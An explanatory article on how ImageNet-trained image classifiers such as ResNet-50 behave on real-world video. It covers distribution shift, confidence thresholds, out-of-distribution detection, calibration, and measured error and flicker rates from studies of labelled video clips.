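# Image classifiers on real-world video: distribution shift and occasional gross errors

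## What is an image classifier, and what is distribution shift?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label, such as "cab" or "traffic light", from a fixed list called its label set. Through most of the 2010s, the best classifiers were convolutional neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure tunes on labelled examples. Researchers mostly train and score these networks on still photographs from the ImageNet collection. People also run them on other material, including video of streets and offices, where they often get the general kind of scene right but occasionally name an object that plainly isn't there. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or classes encountered in training and those encountered in use.

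### From pixels to a label

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, this is 150,528 numbers. The first layer runs small filters over the grid, each a block of weights that often covers 3 by 3 pixels. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and stores the sum. The same weights apply everywhere, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge does so anywhere in the image. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, and a rule (ReLU) replaces every negative value in it with zero.

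Each layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, and each filter produces one feature map. The next layer applies its filters to those maps instead of the pixels, so its values depend on larger patches of the image. With 3-by-3 filters, each value depends on a 5-by-5 patch after two layers and a 7-by-7 patch after three. The patches grow even faster in most networks because certain layers subsample, keeping only every second position. Early filters tend to detect edges and colour contrasts, while later ones tend to detect textures and parts of objects. The network learns these patterns during training rather than having them programmed in.

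Adding layers helps, but very deep networks were hard to train until *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family, with up to 152 layers. Each block of layers in a ResNet computes a correction $F(x)$ to its input $x$ and passes on $x + F(x)$, so when no correction is useful, the block can pass on its input unchanged by making $F(x)$ zero.

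After the last filters, the network averages each map, so that 2,048 maps become a vector $v$ of 2,048 numbers. This step is called global average pooling and comes from *Network In Network* (2013). The vector records how strongly each learned pattern occurred in the picture, but very little about where. A final layer then computes a score for each class $k$, $s_k = w_k \cdot v + b_k$, where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights for that class.

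The softmax formula converts the scores into shares of a total of 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes. The classifier returns the class with the largest share, and that share is its softmax confidence. With three classes and scores of 5, 3 and 1, the shares are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Scores of −5, −7 and −9 give the same shares, because only the differences between scores matter. So a confidence of 0.867 may mean that one class fitted well, or that it fitted badly and the others fitted worse. Because the shares always add up to 1, the formula cannot give the answer "none of these".

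The program computes a confidence for each answer and can do so without knowing the correct label. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images in a set whose highest-scoring label is correct. One has to measure whether the two agree, for example whether about 90 of every 100 answers given with a confidence of 0.9 are right.

### ImageNet's thousand classes

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition (ILSVRC) that made ImageNet the standard test. The full ImageNet collection held about 14 million images in 2014. The competition used a subset with 1,000 classes, and "ImageNet" here means that subset. Its photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, and each has one label. The dataset, unchanged since 2012, has 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

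The classes come from WordNet, an English database that groups synonyms into concepts and arranges them in a hierarchy, so that whippet sits under dog and dog under mammal. No class in the competition is an ancestor of another, so a list with 120 dog breeds cannot also include "dog". Russakovsky and colleagues report that the organisers drew the first year's classes at random from those then in ImageNet and removed the obscure ones by hand, then replaced 90 classes with dog breeds in 2012. The organisers did not choose the classes with streets in mind. The list includes cab, traffic light, street sign and parking meter. It also includes groom, ballplayer and scuba diver, but not pedestrian, tree or pavement.

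A photograph with one label may show several things. The competition dealt with this by letting a program name five classes and counting the answer as correct if any of them matched the label (top-5 accuracy). On that measure, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, now known as AlexNet, won in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. By 2015, a group of ResNets working together had reduced the error rate to 3.57%. The organisers also tried a hierarchical error, in which mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as a smaller error than mistaking a dog for a container ship. They dropped it because it ranked the entries in the same order as the simpler measures. That was a sensible reason for a competition, where only the ranking counts, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know how bad the mistakes are.

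Few people train a network from scratch, since that takes something like a million labelled photographs. People usually fine-tune instead, which means taking a trained network and training it further on new data. Someone who wants to tell six kinds of road vehicle apart can keep the ImageNet filters, replace the final layer with one that has six scores, and continue training on a modest set of vehicle pictures. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, similarly recommends keeping the existing weights and running a few update steps on recent data when inputs drift slowly, as they do when a traffic camera's lens degrades.

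### Video as a series of stills

An image classifier run on video usually classifies each frame separately. The program shrinks the frame to the network's input size, computes the scores and shows the top label. For the frame $x_t$ at time $t$, the classifier $f$ computes the label $f(x_t)$ without using the previous frame, $x_{t-1}$.

An ordinary ImageNet classifier processes each video frame separately and has no memory of earlier ones. A person who saw a cab a thirtieth of a second ago expects to keep seeing it, but the classifier can give neighbouring frames different labels. When the labels match, it is because the frames are alike and produce similar scores. Engineers can add memory from outside the network, for instance by averaging the softmax outputs over the last ten frames, and some other networks take in several frames at once.

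### What a test score is evidence for

The accuracy that researchers report for a classifier comes from a held-out test set, that is, from labelled photographs they kept out of training. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out what such a number can support. The thing one measures is the empirical error, the average over the test examples:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

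For top-1 accuracy, $\ell$ is 0 when the label is right and 1 when it is wrong, so accuracy is $1 - \hat{R}(f)$. We want to know the expected error $R(f)$, the average error over everything the same source could supply. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the test error $\hat{R}(f)$ is a valid measure of $R(f)$ if the test data are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from the same distribution, and there are enough of them.

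Size is rarely the trouble. The standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and for 50,000 images it puts the measured accuracy within about 0.6 percentage points of the true one, with 95% probability. (This assumes a fresh test set. Researchers have reused the popular ones thousands of times, which strains the independence condition.) But "the true one" is the accuracy on further photographs from the same source. Write $P$ for the distribution of the benchmark photographs and $Q$ for that of the frames from some street camera. Then

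$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \big[R_Q(f) - R_P(f)\big]$$

and a test set drawn from $P$, however large, pins down only the first term. The bracket could be close to zero or very large. One finds out by labelling some frames from the camera, or by having a good argument for why $P$ and $Q$ resemble each other in the respects that matter.

Benchmark makers sometimes deliberately remove the distribution shift between training and test data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes how this happened with MNIST, a famous set of handwritten digits. In the original data, the training digits came from employees of the US Census Bureau and the test digits from high-school students. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups before splitting the data again, so that training and test digits would come from the same population. This allowed a cleaner comparison of methods, but it also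 meant that the benchmark could no longer show how well a classifier trained on the employees' digits would work on the students' digits.

Outside benchmarks, nobody does the mixing. In a remark that appears in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021), the statistician David Hand called the assumption that future cases resemble the training cases "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". No general theorem guarantees that a classifier will carry over to new data. In an extreme case from *Dive into Deep Learning*, the pictures stay exactly the same, but from tomorrow every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. No method could detect this from the pictures alone. Any claim that a classifier will carry over therefore rests on an assumption about what has stayed fixed, and the forms of shift differ in what that is.

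### Three forms of shift on a street

**The same objects look different.** The network learned "cab" from photographs in which a cab was the subject. In the video, a cab passes at dusk, blurred and half hidden by a van, but it is still a cab. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$, the correct label for a given picture, does not. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned that texture.

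**The classes occur in different proportions.** ImageNet's validation set has exactly 50 pictures of each class, and 12% of its pictures are of specific dog breeds. An afternoon of street video may contain thousands of frames with traffic lights and none with a komondor. If each class still looks as it did in training, so that $p(x \mid y)$ stays fixed and only $p(y)$ changes, this is label shift. (*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists eight names for it.) Label shift can change overall accuracy even when accuracy on each class stays the same. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of traffic lights right and 60% of street signs. Its overall accuracy is 77.5% on an even mix of the two, but 63.5% when there are nine street signs for every traffic light.

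Pure label shift is fairly benign, because one can estimate the new proportions without labelling any footage. Let $c_{ij}$ be the share of class-$j$ pictures that the network labels $i$, measured on held-out photographs, and let $\mu_i$ be how often it outputs label $i$ on the video. Then

$$\mu_i = \sum_j c_{ij}\, p(y_j)$$

and, if the classifier is reasonably accurate, one can solve these equations for the unknown $p(y_j)$ and reweight the training data to match. The method works only if objects within a class look as they did before and the video contains no class that was missing from training. A street fails on both counts.

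**Some objects in the video belong to none of the classifier's classes.** *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) formalizes this as a setting where one class occurs in the test data but never in the training data, while the known classes keep their appearance. An ImageNet network, for example, has no class for a pedestrian crossing the road, but its softmax still divides all the probability among its thousand classes. At best, the top label is something the pedestrian wears or carries, such as "jean", "backpack" or "umbrella". The remedy is to add classes or let the network give no answer, since better filters or more photographs of the existing classes cannot provide the missing label.

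Textbooks usually add concept shift, where the meaning of a label changes. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of soft drinks, whose names vary by region in the United States. Concept shift matters less when the label set is fixed by WordNet. The other three shifts tend to occur together, though, and real frames fit the definitions loosely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that covariate shift is a useful description only if $p(y \mid x)$ is stable. But a frame that contains a cab, a traffic light and a street sign has three defensible labels, and which one counts as correct depends on who labelled it and for what purpose.

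### Natural shift and adversarial examples

All of this is natural shift, where the inputs changed because the world in front of the camera differs from the world in the photographs. An adversarial example is an input that someone constructed to fool the network. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) distinguishes the two by whether an adversary alters the input to change the prediction. Typically the attacker starts from an image $x$ that the network classifies correctly and searches for a change $\delta$, too small for a person to notice, such that $f(x + \delta) \neq f(x)$. Access to the weights makes the search easy, because the attacker can calculate how each score responds to each pixel and shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that favors a wrong prediction.

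The two kinds of failure require different evidence. A successful attack proves that a misclassified input exists close to a correctly classified one. It is almost no evidence of how often a camera will record such an input, because street footage isn't produced by searching for errors. Estimating that frequency requires sampling footage and counting the errors. Some cases fall in between. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), a survey, lists among the ImageNet variants a set of unmodified images chosen because strong classifiers get them wrong. The error rate on those images mostly reflects how they were chosen, so it is not a good estimate of the error rate on ordinary video.

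## What does an ImageNet network report when it is shown a street?

In August 2016, Filip Piekniewski filmed a street and some corridors and ran the footage through a network trained on ImageNet. News reports were crediting such networks with superhuman vision, and he wanted to know how one would do on scenes that nobody had picked for a benchmark. He described the results in a blog post, *Just how close are we to solving vision?* (2016).

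Piekniewski used a trained copy of ResNet-50, the 50-layer version of ResNet, from the free programming library Keras. He also tried VGG-16, an older convolutional network. For each frame, his program classified the whole picture and then three crops, taken from left to right, to show in more detail what the network responded to. He made six videos, two versions each of one street clip and two office clips. One version showed labels with a softmax confidence of at least 0.2, so that he could see the less certain labels too, and the other showed only those with at least 0.6.

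Piekniewski found ImageNet's selection of labels "somewhat ridiculous", with many dog breeds, strange animals and car models but few things of practical relevance. He wrote that even award-winning networks often make "completely bogus" judgements about an ordinary street, and concluded that a visual system like this would have little or no use in an autonomous device. He also found that the network often captured the gist of the scene but got the exact description horribly wrong.

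A week later, in *Adversarial red flag*, he described the results more mildly as a mixed bag, in which the network captured the gist but made serious mistakes "every once in a while". In the first post, he had said that bogus judgements came "often". He didn't count the errors, so either could be a fair description of the same videos. He also granted that ImageNet has biases and is probably not the best set for testing vision in the real world.

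### What six videos can establish

The test gives no error rate because it had no ground truth (a person's record of what each frame contained) and no rule for deciding when a label matches it. Even whether a label "captured the gist" depends on the viewer. People will disagree, for example, about whether "cab" over a private car captures the gist or is a mistake.

A viewer's impression is a poor guide to how often the network is wrong, because video produces so many labels. A minute at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames, and four classifications per frame make 7,200 labels. A label is a gross error if a person who knows the class definitions would find it obviously wrong. If 1% of the labels were gross errors, a viewer would see 72 of them in a minute, and at 10% they would see 720. Someone watching either clip could reasonably say that the network often gets things badly wrong. The frames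 also aren't independent. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same thing, so a minute of footage may contain only a dozen distinct situations. Footage of one street filmed by one person is also weak evidence about other streets.

None of this undermines the claim that such errors happen. A few clear cases are enough to show that they do, as long as nobody chose the pictures to fool the network, and Piekniewski simply filmed what was near his office.

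The rest of *Adversarial red flag* presents a different kind of evidence, adversarial examples that he made for VGG-16 from photographs and even from a plain grey image. He concluded that the network's perception is rudimentary and rests on disconnected textures, and he warned that a self-driving car must not mistake a pattern of dust on the windscreen for an Indian elephant. He was also promoting an alternative, a vision system with feedback connections that he and some colleagues had recently proposed. The adversarial examples don't show how often real dust would cause such a mistake, and measurements of error rates on video only came later.

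### Would better labels have helped?

Piekniewski expected enthusiasts to object that he should train the network on categories that matter outdoors, such as street, curb and street sign. He agreed that this would help, and he pointed to a demonstration by the company Clarifai, whose broader categories made its output look much more accurate. But he argued that people would find the network's mistakes ridiculous, whereas they might find a confusion between two breeds of terrier only slightly off.

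This reply doesn't quite meet the objection, because we should expect ridiculous labels when an object is out-of-vocabulary, meaning that it has no class. The pavement, for example, has no ImageNet class, so any specific object the network names in its place is wrong, and the highest-scoring one may be as silly as any other. A person limited to ImageNet's thousand terms would also say some odd things about a street, though presumably they would pick the least odd term available. So we can't tell from an absurd label alone whether the network responded badly to the picture or the list lacked the right word.

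Absurd labels for objects that do have a class are more telling. *What Inception Net Doesn't See*, a later blog post, collects failures of Inception, another network trained on ImageNet, and includes only pictures whose correct class is among the thousand. Inception didn't recognise upside-down cars as cars. It labelled sliced apples as cucumbers or other fruits, and geese in the sky as warplanes. It detected grooms in Western dress quite well but missed grooms in Pakistani or Indian dress. These failures are hand-picked, so they give no error rate either, and a few are excusable, such as the one on a cartoon lion. But labelling a goose as a warplane is a gross error, and adding classes wouldn't have fixed it, because the list already included the right one.

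Missing labels therefore can't be the whole explanation. To find out how much of the nonsense in the six videos comes from missing labels, someone would have to check whether a good label existed for each frame that got a bad one.

### How weak evidence becomes a confident label

A closed label set also affects how confident a network is in a wrong label. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) shows a picture of rocks that a network classified as a baseball. The network may even be confident about such a picture, because softmax shares depend only on the differences between scores.

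Suppose a network has just three classes: cab, traffic light and street sign. A clear photograph of a cab gets scores of 4, 2 and 1. A tree, which fits none of the classes, gets −4, −6 and −7. The confidence in "cab" is then

$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+e^{2}+e^{1}} = \frac{54.6}{64.7} \approx 0.84 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4}+e^{-6}+e^{-7}} = \frac{0.0183}{0.0217} \approx 0.84$$

The other two classes get about 0.11 and 0.04 in both cases, so "cab" easily passes a threshold of 0.6, even for the tree.

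These scores are invented, and a real network may well respond differently to a tree. But ordinary training does little to prevent this outcome. For each labelled photograph, training adjusts the weights to reduce $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the share the correct class receives, so again only the gaps between scores matter. ImageNet has no photographs labelled "none of these", and its photographs with trees in the background are always labelled as something else. So no example directly trains the network to keep all its scores low.

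Confidence is also sensitive to small changes. The odds of the top label are

$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = \frac{e^{s_1}}{\sum_{j \neq 1} e^{s_j}}$$

so adding 1.8 to its score multiplies the odds by about six. That is the whole distance between a confidence of 0.2 and one of 0.6, the two thresholds in Piekniewski's videos. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, blame this fast-growing exponential for many high-confidence mistakes. They add that the softmax seldom spreads its shares evenly when the input is unfamiliar.

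One remedy is to keep the information that the softmax throws away, namely the overall level of the scores. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) uses a quantity called the energy:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}$$

A low energy suggests a familiar input. In the example above, the cab and the tree have identical confidences, but the cab has an energy of −4.17 and the tree has 3.83. The paper also gives a real pair, from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's confidence was 1.0 for a familiar picture and 0.99 for a picture from SVHN, a set of house numbers. Their energies were much easier to tell apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

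Another remedy is to stop the classes from competing. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which deals with recognising plant diseases, tests a network with a separate yes-or-no output for each of its five classes. Each output converts its own score into a number between 0 and 1 by the formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$, whatever the other scores are. Scores of −4, −6 and −7 become 0.018, 0.002 and 0.001, all of which mean "no". An existing ImageNet network must be trained with the new outputs before this formula can be used, because softmax training doesn't fix what a score of zero means. Even then, its training examples of "no" are photographs of the other known classes, so a tree is still a new kind of input.

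### What a confidence threshold buys and costs

The easiest way to handle doubtful labels is to hide them, as Piekniewski did. Suppose a network produces 1,000 labels on some footage and 700 of them are right. A confidence threshold of 0.6 might keep 560 of the right labels and 90 of the wrong ones. The share of displayed labels that are right rises from 70% to 86%, but the threshold also hides 140 right labels, and the screen shows no label in 350 cases. The 90 remaining mistakes are also the ones users are most likely to believe, because they come with high confidence.

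An empty screen is hard to interpret. The object may be out-of-vocabulary, or it may be a cab that is too blurred to recognise. The network may even have recognised two objects well. If "cab" and "traffic light" each get 0.45, both labels are correct, but a threshold of 0.6 hides them both. Since the shares add up to 1, at most one label per picture can reach 0.6, even on a crowded street. Classifying crops helps somewhat, because each crop is likely to contain fewer objects.

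A threshold is useful only if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this by measuring how well the highest softmax share for each image separates correct answers from errors, and familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct (or familiar) example has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong (or unfamiliar) one. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

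For errors on familiar kinds of pictures, the AUROC was 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The networks were nonetheless quite sure of their wrong answers, with a mean confidence of 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100. For unfamiliar inputs, the authors used photographs of scenes, printed characters and random noise:

| Training set | Unfamiliar input | AUROC | Mean confidence on unfamiliar input |
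|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scene photographs | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scene photographs | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Printed characters | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Random noise | 90% | 91% |

The network in the last row has a mean confidence of 91% on pure noise, yet its AUROC for detecting noise is 90% because its confidence in real digits is usually higher still. Its confidence is therefore fairly good for ranking inputs, although it is a poor estimate of probability. A threshold of 0.6 would be a poor choice for this network, because a mean of 91% implies that at least three quarters of the noise images had a confidence above it. The right threshold differs between networks, and one has to find it by trying values on data that resemble the inputs the network will receive.

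Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described this method as a general-purpose baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass". But the test was much easier than a street scene, because the image networks had at most 100 classes and most of the unfamiliar inputs looked very different from the training data.

### Calibration under shift

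A network is well calibrated if, at every confidence level, its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. A user who displays only labels with a confidence of at least 0.6 can then expect each one to have at least a 60% chance of being right. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how calibration changes when the inputs change.

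They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and tested it on distorted versions of ImageNet pictures. There were 16 types of distortion, such as blur, each at five levels of intensity, for a total of 80. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into groups $B_s$ by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

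Here $N$ is the number of images, acc is the share of images in a group that the network classifies correctly, and conf is the group's average confidence. If a network classifies every image with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 70% right, its calibration error is 0.1.

The comparison included two common ways of improving calibration, temperature scaling and ensembles. Temperature scaling divides all scores by one number $T$, chosen so that the confidences fit held-out photographs. With $T = 2$, the scores 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the top confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The tree's confidence also falls to 0.63, so temperature scaling cannot separate the two. An ensemble averages the softmax outputs of several networks trained from different random starting points. If one network gives "cab" 0.84 and "street sign" 0.04, and another gives the reverse, each label averages 0.44, so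 disagreement lowers the confidence.

The table shows the calibration errors over the distorted versions of ImageNet:

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

For the plain network, confidence and accuracy differed by about 10 percentage points on the median distortion and by more than 16 points on the worst quarter. Temperature scaling helped, but its error still grew considerably as the distortions became stronger, which makes sense because $T$ was set on clean photographs and isn't adjusted when the picture degrades. Ensembles performed best. Ten networks take ten times the computation of one, but Ovadia and colleagues found that five gave most of the benefit. In a check on CIFAR-10, enlarging a single network by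 doubling the number of filters improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or strong distortion.

A confidence threshold tuned on photographs won't give the same accuracy on street video when the camera shakes or the light fades. The size of the change on real footage is less certain, because the 80 distortions were artificial. Every distorted ImageNet picture also still showed an object with a class. In another test, networks trained on handwritten digits were shown printed characters, which had no correct label, and most methods gave confident answers.

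### Rejecting objects that have no class

Bendale and Boult argued in 2015 that a threshold on softmax confidence addresses the wrong problem, because it rejects uncertain predictions when a real-world classifier needs to reject unknown classes. By their account, only a small fraction of unknown inputs produce low confidence. An "other" class helps with unwanted objects that developers can anticipate, but they cannot collect training pictures of every other object.

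Their alternative, OpenMax, uses the whole pattern of class scores. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the scores for hammerhead and for other sharks, whales and large fish, while those for dogs and baseballs stay low. For each class, OpenMax computes the average pattern over the training photographs that the network classified correctly. It then fits a statistical curve to the largest distances between those photographs' patterns and their average, to estimate how far is too far. When a new picture's pattern lies too far from the average of the winning class, OpenMax shifts weight to an extra answer, "unknown". This can catch rocks that get a high baseball score without the rest of the baseball pattern. An unfamiliar species of shark may slip through because its pattern resembles that of a known shark, so OpenMax's developers recommend also keeping a confidence threshold.

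Such near misses are still a problem. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a test set from mistakes in ImageNet itself. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. The team examined each of these with the help of reverse image searches and a language model's descriptions. They kept 655 images, showing 522 kinds of object that are not on ImageNet's list. One is a fish called a Denison barb, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". (Another 962 of the images turned out to show a listed object after all, and 980 were too ambiguous to use.)

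To compare methods, the researchers set each method's threshold to accept 95% of the images that do belong to a known class, then counted how many of the 655 images it also accepted. ResNet-50, with the highest softmax share as its score, accepted 85.8%, or about 562 images. Using the energy instead was slightly worse for ResNet-50, at 88.9%, but it lowered the rate for ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, from 78.0% to 70.8%. The best of 21 scoring methods brought ResNet-50 down to 80.2%. The best result for any network trained or adapted on ImageNet's labels was 64.4%, from a model with 6.7 billion weights.

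These images are unusually hard, since more than half of them show a close relative of the class ImageNet had assigned them, such as another breed. A pavement or a pedestrian may be easier to reject. ResNet-50 with its best scoring method accepted 64.9% of images from Places, a collection of scene photographs, and 31.4% of a set of plant photographs. The Places figure somewhat overstates the network's errors, because many of those scenes contain an object from an ImageNet class. Another team checked 400 of them and had to remove 247 for this reason. Street footage probably has the same mixture, so a rejection method would need a rule for frames that show, for example, a traffic light, which is an ImageNet class, above a pedestrian, which is not.

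The study is also relevant to the enthusiast's objection about labels. Some newer networks, called vision-language models, compare a picture with written class names, so one can add a class by typing its name. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave these models extra names for things outside ImageNet's list and rejected any picture that matched those names better than the thousand official ones. With the official names alone, the best models accepted 71.8% of the 655 images. When a language model supplied about 20 similar but unlisted objects for every class, the best figure fell to about 51%. When the researchers added the correct names of the 522 kinds of object, it fell to 6.0%.

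For objects that have no class, the enthusiast was largely right, at least about networks of this newer kind, which can tell most of these objects apart from the official classes when given the right words. But the 6.0% result required a list of exactly what was in the test, and nobody has such a list for a street before filming it.

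## How often are classifiers wrong on video frames?

Piekniewski didn't count the errors in his six videos, but in 2019 two teams, one at Google and the other at UC Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon University, counted errors on thousands of short clips. Their headline figures differ widely, and making sense of them requires separating two ways a classifier loses accuracy on video.

Write $A_{\text{photo}}$ for a classifier's accuracy on benchmark photographs and $A_{\text{frame}}$ for its accuracy on frames picked at random from videos. Write $A_{\text{worst}}$ for its worst-frame accuracy, the share of short runs of near-identical frames in which it gets every frame right. Then

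$$A_{\text{photo}} - A_{\text{worst}} = \big[A_{\text{photo}} - A_{\text{frame}}\big] + \big[A_{\text{frame}} - A_{\text{worst}}\big]$$

The first bracket is the accuracy lost in going from photographs to video frames, which comes from distribution shift. The second is the accuracy lost to flicker, where the label changes between neighbouring frames that look the same to a person. A classifier can have one problem without the other. If it labels every passing car "warplane" in every frame, it is badly wrong but doesn't flicker. A classifier trained on footage from the camera it runs on may face no distribution shift but can still get the label wrong for a frame or two.

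### Two collections of labelled video

Counting errors requires video with frames that people have labelled. Both teams used a collection of about 380,000 clips described in *YouTube-BoundingBoxes* (Real, Shlens and colleagues, 2017). To get ordinary footage, its makers chose YouTube videos with fewer than 100 views, which excluded most professional editing, and removed slide shows and videos with very short scenes. The clips last about 19 seconds and look like phone footage. People labelled one frame per second, using 23 everyday categories such as person, dog and train.

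Most of these categories are rare on YouTube, so Real and colleagues first ran image classifiers over the videos and discarded those that seemed unlikely to contain any of the 23. They set the thresholds low to avoid keeping only easy cases. But videos in which the classifiers missed the object entirely were still unlikely to be included, so error rates on this collection may be a bit lower than on random footage.

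The Berkeley team also used ImageNet-Vid, which comes from the ILSVRC contest for detecting objects in video. Its 2017 edition has 4,000 training videos and 1,314 validation videos, with a median length of 12 seconds. Every frame has labels for 30 categories, such as lion, monkey and motorcycle.

The test frames from both collections show an object from a listed category. This makes them easier for a classifier than Piekniewski's street footage, where much of the picture fit no class, and means that missing labels can explain only a few of the errors below.

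### From photographs to frames

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, took 56,209 frames from separate shots in YouTube-BoundingBoxes and had networks classify them into 23 categories. When they tested ImageNet networks of 12 designs without further training, accuracy dropped by 27% on average. They mention this drop only to explain why they then fine-tuned the networks, and they don't describe how they converted ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 23 categories or which accuracy they measured the drop from. The drop is large, but it combines the effects of unfamiliar pictures and unfamiliar categories.

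*Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, by Shankar, Dave and colleagues at Berkeley (2019), uses the WordNet hierarchy to match ImageNet classes to video categories. The 30 ImageNet-Vid categories are ancestors of 293 ImageNet classes, and 22 of the YouTube categories are ancestors of 229. If a network answers "whippet" for a frame that shows a dog, the answer counts as correct. When a frame shows several listed objects, naming any of them counts as correct. Shankar and colleagues don't say how they score a top label from the hundreds of ImageNet classes outside these categories. They may have counted it as an error, or ignored those classes and taken the highest-scoring remaining label, which would make the task easier.

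ResNet-50 is about 76% accurate on ImageNet and 67.5% accurate on single frames from ImageNet-Vid. The real loss is probably larger than this 8.5-point difference, because the video task is easier. On ImageNet, the network has to tell 120 breeds of dog apart, while on the video frames it only has to recognise a dog.

A fair comparison between photographs and video frames requires the same categories for both. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for 204 ImageNet networks. For each video collection, they used only the ImageNet test photographs in its categories. Accuracy on these photographs predicted accuracy on the frames well. A line fitted to the standard networks accounted for 95% of the variation on ImageNet-Vid and 83% on the YouTube frames. Networks that classify photographs better therefore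 usually classify frames better too, though they are still less accurate on frames than on photographs.

Taori and colleagues suggest that the fit is poorer on YouTube because its categories don't match ImageNet's classes well. For example, ImageNet has no "person" class, so a network shown a woman in a kitchen can be correct only by predicting a class such as "groom" or "ballplayer". This mismatch probably contributes to ResNet-50's accuracy of only 57.0% on the YouTube frames.

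In one of their smaller experiments, Shankar and colleagues removed the label problem by training a new ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with only the 30 video categories as labels. It classified 61.0% of the ImageNet-Vid frames correctly. After fine-tuning on frames from the ImageNet-Vid training videos, it classified 77.8% correctly. The labels were the same both times, so the gain of 16.8 points must come from training on video frames or simply from training on more images. This is the best indication in either study of how much the look of the footage affects accuracy.

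Real and colleagues had made a similar comparison two years earlier with COCO, a collection of photographs that shares the 23 categories. They measured mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that is high when a network ranks the pictures containing a category above the others. A network trained on COCO scored 0.83 on COCO photographs and 0.77 on the video frames. A network of the same design trained on the video scored 0.93 on video and 0.66 on the photographs. Each network scored higher on the kind of picture it was trained on, so the footage isn't harder in itself.

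### How often a neighbouring frame goes wrong

To study flicker separately, Gu and colleagues trained all 24 of their networks on YouTube frames. They trained each of the 12 designs once from scratch and once starting from ImageNet weights. Those trained from scratch reached accuracies of 72.5% to 80.4%, and the fine-tuned ones reached 83.9% to 88.7%.

Each test frame then served as an anchor frame, the reference with which one compares its neighbours. Gu and colleagues took five frames before it and five after it, at 15 frames per second, so the furthest was a third of a second away. They defined robustness as the probability that the classifier $f$ is right about a neighbour $x'$, given that it was right about the anchor $x$, where $y$ is the correct label:

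$$R = P\big(f(x') = y \,\mid\, f(x) = y\big)$$

Comparing accuracy on anchors with accuracy on neighbours wouldn't have been enough, because there is no reason for an anchor to be easier to classify than the frame next to it. Suppose a network classifies 88 of 100 anchors correctly. In the next frames, it gets three of those 88 wrong and three of the other 12 right. Accuracy is 88% both times, which hides the flicker, but $R$ is 85/88, or about 97%.

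Classifiers were more likely to misclassify neighbouring frames that were further away in time. According to Shankar and colleagues, the best networks in this test lost about 3% in accuracy for frames up to 0.3 seconds away. More accurate networks were also more robust, so a better classifier is part of the solution to flicker.

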